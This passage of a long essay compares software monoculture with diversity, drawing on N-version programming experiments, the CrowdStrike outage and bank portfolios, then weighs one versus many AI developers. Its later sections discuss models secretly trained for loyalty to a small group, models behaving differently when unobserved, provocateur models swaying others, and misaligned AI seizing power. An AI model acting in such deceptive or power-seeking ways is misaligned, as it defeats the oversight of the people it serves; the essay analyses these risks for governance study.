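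Bruce Schneier, one of the seven authors, later objected to the monoculture argument in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier on Security, 2010). He argued that two operating systems are little better than one, unlike the hundreds of potato varieties that South American farmers grow. He also thought that experts could make one system far safer than less skilled staff could make two. With ten unrelated operating systems, a flaw in one would endanger only about a tenth of an organisation's machines, but Bradner (2004) doubted that anyone could find more than three unrelated ones.

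### Which attacks diversity stops

In 2007 the US Air Force planned to run almost identical software on all its new desktop computers. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, computer scientists at Cornell University, brought experts together to consider the danger. Schneider (2008) reports in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* that the danger depended on the kind of attack.

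Many attacks exploit mistakes people make when setting up a machine. A monoculture helps against these because experts can design one setup carefully and copy it everywhere, whereas a varied network probably has at least one badly configured machine. But a monoculture is dangerous when attacks exploit errors in the software itself, because one error exposes every machine.

Diversity can also help an attacker who needs only one way in. Computers on an internal network often trust each other, so an intruder who controls one can use it to take over the rest. On such a network, each additional kind of machine raises the risk because it gives the intruder another set of flaws to try.

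Workshop participants recommended that the Air Force go ahead with its monoculture. They believed setup mistakes were the most common weakness, although they had no data to confirm it. They also expected attackers to turn to software errors once these mistakes were fixed, so they recommended adding some diversity automatically. Windows Vista, then the newest version of Windows, could do this by placing parts of the operating system at random positions in memory. Many attacks work only if the attacker knows where certain code is, so an attack that succeeds on one machine will usually crash another instead of taking control of it.

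This resembles the mixture of Koshihikari rice lines. The machines look identical to users and differ only in the detail that attackers rely on. Geer had lost his job as chief technology officer of a consulting company after co-writing the 2003 report, and he felt "total vindication" when Microsoft announced the feature, according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). But the protection works only some of the time, and a crash may be almost as harmful as a takeover if the machine is directing a military operation.

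### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Random memory positions make an error harder to exploit, but every machine still contains it. A more ambitious approach, N-version programming, is to have several teams write the same program separately, in the hope that they will make different errors. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the output that most of them produce. If each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, the majority will be wrong on about three inputs in a million.

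By the 1980s engineers were already using pairs of programs to check each other. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the flaps and slats on the wings, and the system disconnected itself if they disagreed. Swedish railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red when the results differed. Such a pair gives a wrong command only if both programs make the same mistake, but it stops whenever either one fails, so the design suits systems that can stop safely.

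This safeguard depends on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in 1984 with a simple anti-missile program, and described the experiment in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. The program had to check radar readings against 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fitted inside a circle of a given size, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a version from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another.

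Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each one, so that the tests would not remove the same errors from every program. They then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. A version failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from the reference.

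Each program was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 127 expected if they failed independently (The Shape of Code, *Reliability via N-version programming?*, 2026).

| Programs failing on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
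| 5 to 8 | 119 |

Programs from different universities also failed on the same inputs, so habits shared by students at one university can't explain all of the shared failures. One Irvine program failed on 97 inputs, and one Virginia program failed on 94 of those. The Virginia program failed on only 0.2% of all inputs, so less than one shared failure would be expected by chance.

### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

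Some of the errors were slips, such as typing the wrong letter in one line of code. The errors that programs shared were subtler. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 180 degrees or zero, but more than one programmer checked for only one of these. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two methods agree in exact arithmetic but not always on a computer, which rounds its numbers.

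Knight and Leveson suggested that different people go wrong in the same places because some parts of a problem are harder than others. They did not think the specification had caused these errors. When they asked the students which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. Testing may strengthen the pattern, because it catches slips more easily than misunderstandings.

Programs can fail on the same inputs even if their authors have nothing in common except the task. Suppose no program fails on 99% of inputs, and each program has a 10% chance of failing on any of the hard inputs that make up the other 1%. Each program then fails on 0.1% of inputs. If these failures were independent, two programs would both fail on one input in a million. Instead, they both fail on 1% of the hard inputs, or one input in 10,000 overall, a hundred times as many.

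More generally, let *θ* be the chance that a program fails on a given input. The chance that two programs both fail on a randomly chosen input is the average of *θ*², which equals

(average of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*

The first term is the prediction under independence, and the second is zero only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee published this argument in 1985, and Littlewood and Miller later extended it to teams that use different methods. An input that is hard for one method may be easy for another, so deliberately varying the methods can reduce joint failures in a way that hiring more people alone cannot.

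Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it. The experiment does have limits, since it covered one small task and used students. But the student with the most experience of this kind of programming also wrote a version with several errors that other versions shared.

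In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They used 23 AI models and three programming languages to write 69 versions, of which 48 passed the first 200 tests. There were 429 inputs on which at least two of these 48 versions failed together, compared with 115 expected if the versions failed independently. The most common mistake was again geometric. Many of the programs wrongly assumed that the smallest circle enclosing three points always passes through all three. Versions in different languages often failed on exactly the same inputs.

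Having separate makers therefore doesn't guarantee that programs will fail independently, but combining several versions can still help. When Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and let the majority decide, the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131. Much of this gain came from outvoting one program that accounted for more than half of all the individual failures. Voting could not remove an error that two of the three programs shared.

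It is also hard to show that the programs in a particular set fail independently. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish this for systems that must almost never fail. Joint failures in such systems should be so rare that nobody could run the programs long enough to count them.

### One update, 8.5 million crashes

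Organisations that write or buy most of their software separately can still fail together if they share one component. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its software. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) explains that the software was built to take 20 input fields, but the update supplied 21. The mismatch made the software read memory it should not have, and the computers crashed.

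Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike update snafu affected 8.5 million Windows devices*. The damage was large because many of the businesses that run critical services used CrowdStrike. TechTarget's *If technology breaks, can you keep your business running?* cites an estimate that the outage directly cost America's 500 largest companies $5.4 billion. About 99% of the affected software was back online after ten days, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

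CrowdStrike was far from a monoculture by its share of all Windows machines. The cap Geer and colleagues proposed would not have covered it either, because CrowdStrike doesn't make an operating system. Like Texas cytoplasm in maize, the software was popular for a good reason and had a weakness its users did not know about.

Buying security software from several companies would have limited the damage, but a supplier can provide some of the same protection more cheaply by sending each update to a few machines first. For a few hours, the machines run different versions, and a faulty update can crash only the few that have it.

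### A cluster with no known common cause

Failures that happen close together may have no shared cause. In mid-November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) within about a week. TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years* (2026) describes one researcher's analysis, which found this was the worst run of outages since August 2013. The FAA's failure led to the longest nationwide halt to departing flights in 25 years.

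Microsoft attributed its outage to a hidden defect in a network fix, JPMorgan Chase to a software bug, and Apple to an internal update. At the FAA, a contractor replacing old cables installed a router that flooded the air-traffic network with data, according to Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026). The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack, the Associated Press reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026).

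Independent events sometimes cluster. If major outages occur independently at an average rate of one a week, five or more will fall in the same week about once every five years. If the average is one every two weeks, that will happen only about once in 110 years. Whether coincidence is a good explanation for a cluster therefore depends heavily on how often major outages normally happen and which outages count as major.

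AI tools are finding many more software flaws than before, and organisations' rush to fix them may also have contributed to the outages. Microsoft's monthly security release dealt with 1,235 flaws in November 2026, up from 63 a year earlier. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, attributed the NSA's outage to such a fix. Observer's columnist, who advises technology executives but has no inside knowledge of the incidents, thinks overstretched staff contributed to some of the others. If so, outages would cluster even without a shared component, because some weeks are riskier for everyone, just as some inputs were harder for all the programmers.

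### When every bank diversifies

Banks spread their money over many investments so that one bad investment cannot ruin them. In 2011, Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England and Robert May, an ecologist who had studied the stability of large ecosystems, applied ecological ideas to banking in *Nature*. They argued that when all banks do the same thing, each may be safer while the whole system becomes more likely to collapse (Scientific American, *Can ecological models explain global financial markets--and make them more stable?*).

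Suppose there are three banks and three assets, such as property loans in three regions. Each asset has a 10% chance of becoming worthless in a given year, independently of the others, and a bank fails if it loses at least half of its money. If each bank holds a different asset, each has a 10% chance of failing, and the chance that all three fail together is 0.1³, or 0.1%.

If every bank instead puts a third of its money into each asset, a bank fails only if at least two assets become worthless, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. Each bank is much safer, but all three now hold the same portfolio, so if one fails they all do. Joint collapse is therefore 28 times as likely as before. The last two rows of the table repeat the comparison with nine assets.

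| What the banks hold | A given bank fails | At least one fails | All three fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three assets, one per bank | 10% | 27% | 0.1% |
| Three assets, same mixture for all | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Nine assets, a different three per bank | 2.8% | 8.2% | 0.002% |
| Nine assets, same mixture for all | 0.09% | 0.09% | 0.09% |

When each bank diversifies by holding the same mixture of assets, the banks no longer differ from one another. This can still be worthwhile, because the average number of failures also falls. With three assets, suppose that each failure costs one unit when at least one bank survives. Holding the same mixture is then worse overall only if a joint collapse costs more than 11 units. A joint collapse might well cost that much, since no healthy bank would be left to lend to businesses or take over the failed banks' customers.

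The nine-asset case shows that banks can diversify without becoming identical. When each holds a different three assets, every bank is as safe as with the three-asset mixture, and joint collapse is extremely unlikely. Each bank could make itself safer by spreading its money over all nine, but if they all did so, joint collapse would become about 40 times as likely. A regulator that looks at one bank at a time would approve of the change, while one concerned with the whole system might reward banks for diversifying in different ways. Real assets tend to fall together in a recession, which makes every arrangement in the table riskier than it appears.

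VoxEU's *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system* gives further reasons why banks may become too similar. A government is more likely to rescue banks that fail together than one that fails alone, so each bank has a reason to take the same risks as the others. A bank that copies its rivals also makes it more likely that they will all fail together, but it has no reason to consider the harm to the others.

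The same choice arises when organisations use algorithms to make decisions such as whom to hire. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, warn against condemning a shared algorithm by quick analogy with farming. They argue that combining many different algorithms into one can produce decisions at least as good as those they make separately, although this may be hard in practice. Such a combination is like the mixture that all the banks hold. It makes fewer mistakes on average, but all its users make the same remaining mistakes.

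### What variety costs

Writing N versions of a program costs roughly N times as much as writing one. Coding agents have made this much cheaper, but people must still maintain what the agents produce. Each additional operating system also has its own security fixes, which staff must test before installing. Uniform machines are cheaper to manage, and employees who move between offices need less retraining.

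Different systems also have to work together, which usually requires a common standard. Geer and colleagues wanted Microsoft to publish the technical details that other companies needed to make compatible software. Without such standards, customers find it hard to leave the dominant supplier. But every system that follows a standard shares its weaknesses, so Schneider describes standards as a form of monoculture. Randomizing memory positions offers no protection against a flaw in the standard itself.

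Programming languages can create the same exposure. In autumn 2026, AI tools helped find serious flaws in PHP, a language used by websites around the world. Organisations that otherwise had little software in common had to install fixes at the same time, and some of their systems did not restart properly afterwards.

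## The case for many different AI developers

Varied software can keep one faulty update from crashing every computer. People who want many AI developers hope for similar protection, but many of them worry more about who would control a single, very powerful AI.

There are four arguments for having many AI developers. Rival developers can expose one another's abuses of power. Their systems can check each other for faults. Several attempts at alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend, are more likely to include one that works. And a flaw in one design does less harm if many people use systems with other designs. Only the argument about power clearly requires several developers, because one developer could in principle supply the varied systems or methods that the other three require.

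### One Western project or several

Some plans for governing AI would merge the work of the leading Western companies into a single project, which is called centralisation. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, compares centralisation with keeping several projects. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Forethought describes its comparison as a rough note and treats its conclusions as tentative.

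Companies competing to build AGI first have a reason to neglect safety, and merging them would remove that competition. The gain might be small, because teams inside one project can race each other too, and governments could regulate several companies instead of merging them. Competition can also encourage care. A company that wants to seem more responsible than its rivals may publish safety research or look for faults in their systems. Customers may also choose safer products, if they can identify them.

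Merging Western AI projects could either ease or intensify the race between the United States and China. Pooling the West's computing power might lengthen the American lead, which would make it easier for the United States to slow down when its systems become dangerous. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and a huge American project might be slow and bureaucratic. Politicians who had defended the merger as a way to beat China would also find it harder to order a pause.

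Forethought is just as unsure about security. The main thing to protect is a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them can run the model. If one theft is enough to put a dangerous model in the wrong hands, several projects form a one-failure system. Suppose three projects each have an independent 10% chance of having their weights stolen. The chance of at least one theft is then 27%. A single project could spend more on defence and would probably get more government help, but it would also be a more tempting target. If the extra attacks raised its risk of theft to 27%, merging the three projects would not have reduced the risk.

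Centralising AI development might do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the resources to attack a well-defended project and would have a stronger motive to do so.

### Power without rivals

Forethought's best guess is that centralising Western AI development in a single project would do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. That project would have more resources than any one of several competing companies. Fewer outsiders would have both the skill to notice misconduct and a reason to expose it. With no competitor to take its customers, the project would have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would fall further behind. It would probably work more closely with the US government than several companies would, because a president has limited attention to divide among them.

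The worst outcome would be a coup that led to permanent dictatorship. Someone inside the project might train its models to be secretly loyal to a small group, so that they appeared to serve the public but would help that group seize power. Detection is an all-must-fail system, because the plot stays hidden only if every outside group able to examine the models misses it. If each group has a 20% chance of discovering the plot, one group will miss it 80% of the time, but five independent groups will all miss it only 33% of the time. The groups would need to use different tests, since five groups relying on the same test would do little better than one.

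This protection requires separate developers. If one project ran ten very different models, the same people would still control all ten and decide who could inspect them.

Rules could place some of the limits on a single AI project that competitors otherwise would. The law might require the project to let many companies adapt and sell its models, and forbid it to lobby politicians or invest in the media. Forethought doubts that such rules would last, because a powerful project could ignore them more easily than a company can ignore its competitors.

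Having several developers doesn't guarantee safety. Each additional developer is another group that might try to seize power, and if one developer's systems are far ahead, the others may see what is happening but be too weak to stop it. One remedy Forethought suggests is to make the leader sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best one, which would limit its lead.

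Power can also become more concentrated without a merger. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all called for slower development. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reports that Aidan Gomez, the founder of the smaller developer Cohere, asked whether a handful of dominant companies should set safety rules for the whole world. Gomez has a commercial interest in the answer. But Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that the companies would need an exemption from competition law to slow down together, and such an agreement would reduce the rivalry that the case for many developers relies on.

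### What the verdict depends on

Some people support centralisation because they think it will happen anyway, as training becomes too expensive for more than one project. Forethought replies that higher costs will probably reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both still cover their costs. Governments can also get involved in AI by contracting with several companies, as they do with weapons makers.

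The case against centralisation is weaker if AI systems are very dangerous. The note puts the risk of catastrophe at below 10% for misaligned systems, which pursue aims their developers and users did not intend. It says that a high enough risk would outweigh the danger of concentrated power. Hindustan Times reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%.

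Forethought also assumes that several companies could protect their weights well enough with the government's help. Two years later, they had apparently not done so. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano, an alignment researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can secure their weights and research secrets. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, while American companies were still developing it.

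Even so, a merger would not necessarily solve the problem. Forethought thinks that how well a government manages AI development matters more than whether it chooses one project or several. A good single project might do only the initial training and safety tests, then share its models with companies that adapt and sell them. If there were several projects, each might need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model.

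### AIs that check each other

Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and science-fiction author, is more confident that many developers are safer than one. He was born in Egypt under a dictatorship and grew up hearing how the government had lied to its citizens.

In *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, Naam contrasts a "Singleton" world with a "Plural" one. In the Singleton world, safety depends on one extremely powerful AI that trustworthy people have designed well. In the Plural world, almost everyone has access to powerful AI, and safety comes from checks and balances among many systems. Naam expects accidents and misuse in the Plural world but thinks it would avoid the extreme concentration of power behind some of the last century's worst catastrophes.

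Naam (2026), in *Plural AI*, wants AI developers to "use each other's AIs, to check each other's AIs". One company's model might check another's for security holes, or for signs that it behaves differently when unobserved. As when outside groups check a model for a secret loyalty, a fault goes undetected only if every checker misses it.

It matters most that AI checkers differ from each other and from the model they examine. Checkers with similar training could make the same mistakes, as the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did. A single company could build several different checkers, but it might hide an embarrassing result that a competitor would have reason to publish. Having separate developers therefore makes disclosure more likely, even where it adds little variety. Someone must still have the power to correct or shut down a model that fails the check.

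Naam thinks that even competition among several companies that keep their weights private is much less risky than having one laboratory, and that models with openly available weights reduce the risk of monopoly further.

Naam said this preference for many different AIs would change if he came to believe that "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk". If that were true, a single AI failure could be catastrophic, and the objection that every new developer adds another chance of disaster would fully apply.

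The disagreement is partly about what AI is like. Naam compares it to the printing press and the internet rather than to nuclear weapons, and recalls that Pope Alexander VI demanded control over printing in 1501 because presses could spread evil as well as useful books. The comparison is a fair reason to be wary of authorities that want to control a new technology, but a printing press cannot pursue aims of its own, as an AI might. One reader of Naam's earlier essay objected that diversity may not protect us when the technology itself is dangerous, giving the example of a world with many kinds of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

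Naam places the burden of proof on those who want central control and asks them for extremely strong evidence instead of hypotheticals. Forecasts don't meet that standard. Christiano told Patel that, if nobody slows down, there is a one in three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, but this is one expert's estimate. Waiting for stronger evidence is risky, though, because the clearest evidence that a model can cause extinction might come only after the model is built.

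### More attempts at alignment

Nobody yet knows how to make sure that a superintelligence would do what people intend. According to Patel, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control one. This is a reason to try several. If five approaches each have a 30% chance of working, independently of one another, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If there is a 50% chance that they all succeed or fail together, as in the common-fate model, the chance that at least one works falls to 57%.

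The calculation treats the search as an all-must-fail system, which is right only if failed attempts do little harm. Developers who test an approach on a weak system can learn from its failure and try something else. Evolution can also search by trial and error, because a population can lose most of its members and still recover. But if five developers each build a superintelligence using a different approach, and any failure is fatal, everyone needs all five approaches to work. The chance of that is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%.

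Developers must also be able to recognise when one of them has found an approach that works, and the others must adopt it. But a bad approach may pass every available test, and a company may keep a good one to itself. If all goes well and everyone adopts the successful approach, the variety disappears, and any flaw that the tests missed will be in every system.

The search needs different approaches more than it needs different companies. One large project could pay five teams to try five approaches, and the teams could share results more easily than competitors could. But the project's leaders might spend most of the money on their favourite approach.

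Yann LeCun's career is an example. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on the methods behind modern AI, was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. He thinks the industry relies too heavily on large language models, which learn mainly from text, and calls the result a "monoculture". His own approach uses "world models", which learn from sources such as video to predict the consequences of actions. According to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026), this work began at Meta but became less popular there as the company focused on catching up with its competitors. LeCun left and started AMI Labs, which has raised $1.03 billion to continue the work.

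AMI Labs, a new developer, kept an unusual approach going after Meta, a large one, had lost interest in it. But Meta lost interest because of competition, so rivalry among developers can also reduce the variety of their methods. AMI Labs' systems might prove easier to control because they plan by predicting what their actions will do, but this has not yet been shown.

### Flaws that stop at one design

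The resilience argument is the closest to the case for mixed crops. If ten hospitals rely on the same AI model, one flaw can stop all ten, but if they use ten unrelated models, it will stop only one. Society would then lose every hospital at once only if all ten models failed together. Ten companies that all sell versions of one model would not provide this protection, because every version would share the part that fails.

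Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), from Hector Zenil's group at King's College London, argue in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* that perfect alignment is mathematically impossible. They propose that people instead maintain a population of AI systems with different aims, so that no single system dominates.

The proof in the paper's *Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI* shows that no method can always predict whether the outputs of an AI agent, a system that can take actions on its own, will eventually settle into a stable pattern. It builds on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether the program will ever stop. The researchers imagine an agent that runs another program in the background and settles down only if that program stops. A method that could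 always predict whether agents settle could therefore also tell whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

The result assumes that an agent can run any program, with no limit on time or memory, and it rules out only a method that works for every possible agent. Engineers can prove that many particular programs stop, and the result does not prevent them from proving something useful about a particular AI. It also does not show that every capable AI will be misaligned, because an agent might behave well even if nobody can predict its behaviour. An agent whose behaviour does settle down might still settle on doing harm.

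The argument also creates a difficulty for the proposed remedy, which relies on AI systems influencing each other. The supplement states that steering an AI is impossible for the same reason as predicting it. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues answer that a population allows some "soft controllability", which falls short of full control. But if partial control is enough for a population, it may be enough for a single system too.

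They call their remedy "agentic neurodivergence", which means deliberately giving agents different objectives. One agent might seek the best overall outcome while another follows strict moral rules, and others might value truth or novelty. These differences are more fundamental than the random variation between two answers from the same model. They argue in the supplement that if the agents are independent and have unrelated objectives, the probability that all of them behave harmfully at once falls exponentially as their number grows.

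That is the formula *p*ⁿ for a system that fails only if every part fails. It applies only if the agents fail independently, and even a small shared weakness would undermine that independence. It also counts only the case in which every agent turns harmful. An earlier version of the paper, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025), introduced the experiment as a test of this claim. The published results don't show how the chance of joint harm changes with the number of agents.

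### An experiment with arguing models

The researchers had AI models debate ten ethical topics, including euthanasia, free speech and the treatment of animals. One sample question was what would most effectively stop people exploiting nature, even if it required radical changes to civilisation. The researchers used written instructions to assign the models roles with different aims, such as putting human welfare first or maximising efficiency, but the models weren't trained to have those aims.

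One set of debates used ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok and Meta's LLaMA, and a human expert tried to provoke them into extreme positions. (The study groups LLaMA with the proprietary models, although people can download its weights.) The other set used open models, two of which, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama, were instructed to act as provocateurs. The participants took turns, and each debate ended after 50 comments or 45 minutes, or earlier if it became repetitive.

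Software then scored all 1,029 comments for stability, based on changes in their meaning, emotional tone and complexity. The researchers counted a participant as having changed their opinion if their score dropped below a cut-off, usually the median score for the topic minus half the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If scores are spread evenly around the median, a quarter will fall below that cut-off, even in a debate where nobody changes their mind. Fixed upper and lower limits on the cut-off reduce this problem but don't remove it.

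The proprietary models' opinions rarely changed and covered a narrow range of ideas. The open models' opinions changed often, mostly because of the provocateurs, and their comments formed more than twelve clusters of similar meaning. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that this greater variety makes a population of AI systems more resilient.

The results don't support this conclusion. They measure how much the models' statements varied, not whether that variety prevented any harm. The provocateurs got some of the other open models to accept or tolerate their subversive arguments. The proprietary models were more resilient, if resilience means that a few harmful members cannot win over the rest of the population.

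King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) gives a reason to prefer open models anyway. Models that resist bad influence may also resist correction if they are already harmful. This is plausible, but testing it would require trying to correct proprietary models that are already harmful.

The two groups also differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of variety. A person provoked one group and two AI models provoked the other, and the open group seems to have had more participants, which could by itself produce more clusters. A better test would copy the experiments on crop diseases. Researchers would build groups that differed only in how varied their agents were, add a harmful agent to each, and measure how much damage it did in a task where damage was possible.

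### Many contributors to one model

LeCun chairs AMI Labs and also advises Project Tapestry. The AI Alliance (2026), a coalition of more than 200 organisations, launched the project in April. LeCun argues that AI is becoming basic infrastructure and "should not be controlled by a handful of private entities". At a United Nations event in 2026, he also warned that if a few American and Chinese companies' assistants supply most of the world's information, they will narrow the range of opinions and languages, according to the G20 Interfaith Forum's *UN Open Source Week 2026 Part 1*.

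Most countries cannot afford to train a leading model alone, so Tapestry would let many of them train one together. In federated training, each participant trains the model on its own computers and shares the resulting weights but not its data. Each participant could then adapt the shared model to its own laws, language and values. In a first trial, four sites, including ones in India and Australia, trained shared models this way, according to the AI Alliance's *Frontier · Sovereign AI*.

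Tapestry would spread control among more people, which helps address the argument from power, but it would do less for resilience. All the adapted versions would start from the same model and could inherit its flaws, just as the varied maize hybrids of 1970 shared Texas cytoplasm. Cultural differences between the versions might be exactly what a country wants, but they would not protect against a security flaw in the original model. AMI Labs adds only one developer but could do more for resilience because its systems work differently.

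### Decentralised defence

Another way to limit damage is to make potential victims harder to hurt. In his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, argued for speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack and don't require people to trust a central protector. He called this "d/acc", where the *d* can stand for "defensive" or "decentralised". His examples include cleaner indoor air to slow pandemics and software that is harder to hack.

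Naam makes a similar argument about cybersecurity. He thinks defenders will have the advantage in the long run, but expects more break-ins at first because attackers adopt new tools faster. Wide access to AI would help owners of websites and power grids find their own weaknesses. He adds that many current attackers get help from closed commercial models by using deceptive prompts to get around safeguards, so keeping weights private does not keep AI away from attackers.

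Losses from cyberattacks add up, as failed harvests do. Each organisation that secures its own systems reduces the total damage, and no single break-in ruins everyone. Defenders need access to good tools, which one developer could sell to all of them. More developers would help mainly by lowering prices and giving defenders an alternative if one company refused to serve them. The argument is much weaker for a weapon that has to succeed only once, such as an engineered virus that spreads worldwide.

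Buterin was also less confident than Naam that many competing AIs would keep each other in check, because he feared the balance would be unstable. He drew on experience with Ethereum, whose community tries to keep any one program from running more than half of the network, much as Geer and colleagues proposed for operating systems. The most popular program became less dominant, but Buterin credited deliberate effort for this and did not think the market alone would have done it.

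## The case that each added developer adds risk

Having many AI systems check one another protects people only if good systems can contain a bad one. If they cannot, each new developer adds another chance of disaster, even if every developer is careful and none is in a hurry.

### An urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes the fact that humanity has not yet drawn one to luck rather than wise policy. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

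A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that physicists had instead found a way to make one from a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long or confiscated all the glass, and people with a grudge, a ransom demand or curiosity would probably have destroyed many cities.

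Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. Devastation means at least 15% of the world's people dying, or world output falling by more than half and staying that low for over a decade. The world is exposed because states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no authority can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered badly for it. Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he doesn't claim that it is true.

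A black ball can cause harm by accident. In 1954 American scientists expected a bomb test to release the energy of 6 megatons of TNT, but it released 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Nine years earlier, their colleagues had relied on another calculation, which correctly showed that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere.

The number of people who can do harm matters most when one success is enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose any five fairly skilled people could build a small nuclear bomb in a year. Bostrom thinks most cities might survive, since each bomb would destroy only one. But if the same effort produced a germ that could kill billions from a single release, civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

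### A separate draw for each project

A reader of Forethought's note on centralisation applied Bostrom's urn to AI in a reply. The reader treats each ball as a particular AI system, whereas Bostrom treats it as a technology that everyone may eventually have once one inventor has drawn it. Two projects that use the same technology can therefore draw different colours. More projects mean more draws, and if one misaligned system can be fatal, the projects form a one-failure system.

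The argument needs a further premise, because an aligned AI might protect people from a misaligned one. The critic believes that human extinction and loss of control are offence-dominant, meaning that attackers would beat defenders with equal resources. People die easily and cannot be restored from a copy, as an AI might be. Assassins have killed 8% of American presidents in office. Engineered pandemics seem easier to start than to stop. An aligned system that arrives three months before a misaligned one would therefore provide little protection.

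These examples support a weaker claim than the critic needs. An assassin can defeat a president's bodyguards, but the country survives and appoints a successor. The critic accepts that killing everyone with current technology would be hard, but argues that a misaligned AI might not need to kill everyone, because it could take power by threatening a small number of people. The critic also accepts that some defences would work, but most of these, such as a treaty banning advanced AI, amount to central control.

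Each draw from the urn represents a system, not a company. A single developer that trains ten models, each with an independent 5% risk of being bad, has a 40% chance of producing at least one bad model. Merging companies therefore helps only if the merged project makes fewer draws or more careful ones. The critic wants one controlled project to inspect each system closely, use the aligned ones for alignment research, and draw again only when the odds have improved, whereas separate companies have no shared way of deciding to stop.

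Even a single official project would not control all AGI development if outsiders could copy its work. Asya Bergal, writing for the research group AI Impacts, worries that a very large number of people might be able to build unsafe AGI before anyone can build safe AGI. Large organisations make most of the advances, but small teams follow closely and reproduce impressive results with far fewer resources. Researchers also have a strong habit of sharing their work, and a company that became secretive might find it harder to recruit them. If outsiders can copy the leading companies, merging those companies would remove only a few of the developers who might build unsafe AGI.

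Bostrom notes that a careful first inventor helps little if many careless ones soon get the same technology, unless someone has made the world safer in the meantime.

### Whether one good project can save the rest

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's note, both answered the critic. Hadshar pointed out that more projects also mean more attempts at alignment, and she was less worried about a misaligned system surrounded by powerful aligned ones than about one with no rivals. Davidson went further and argued that one responsible company might be enough to make the rest safe. It could find a method of alignment and share it, show by experiment that ordinary training produces AI systems that seek power, or work out safety practices that other companies could afford to copy.

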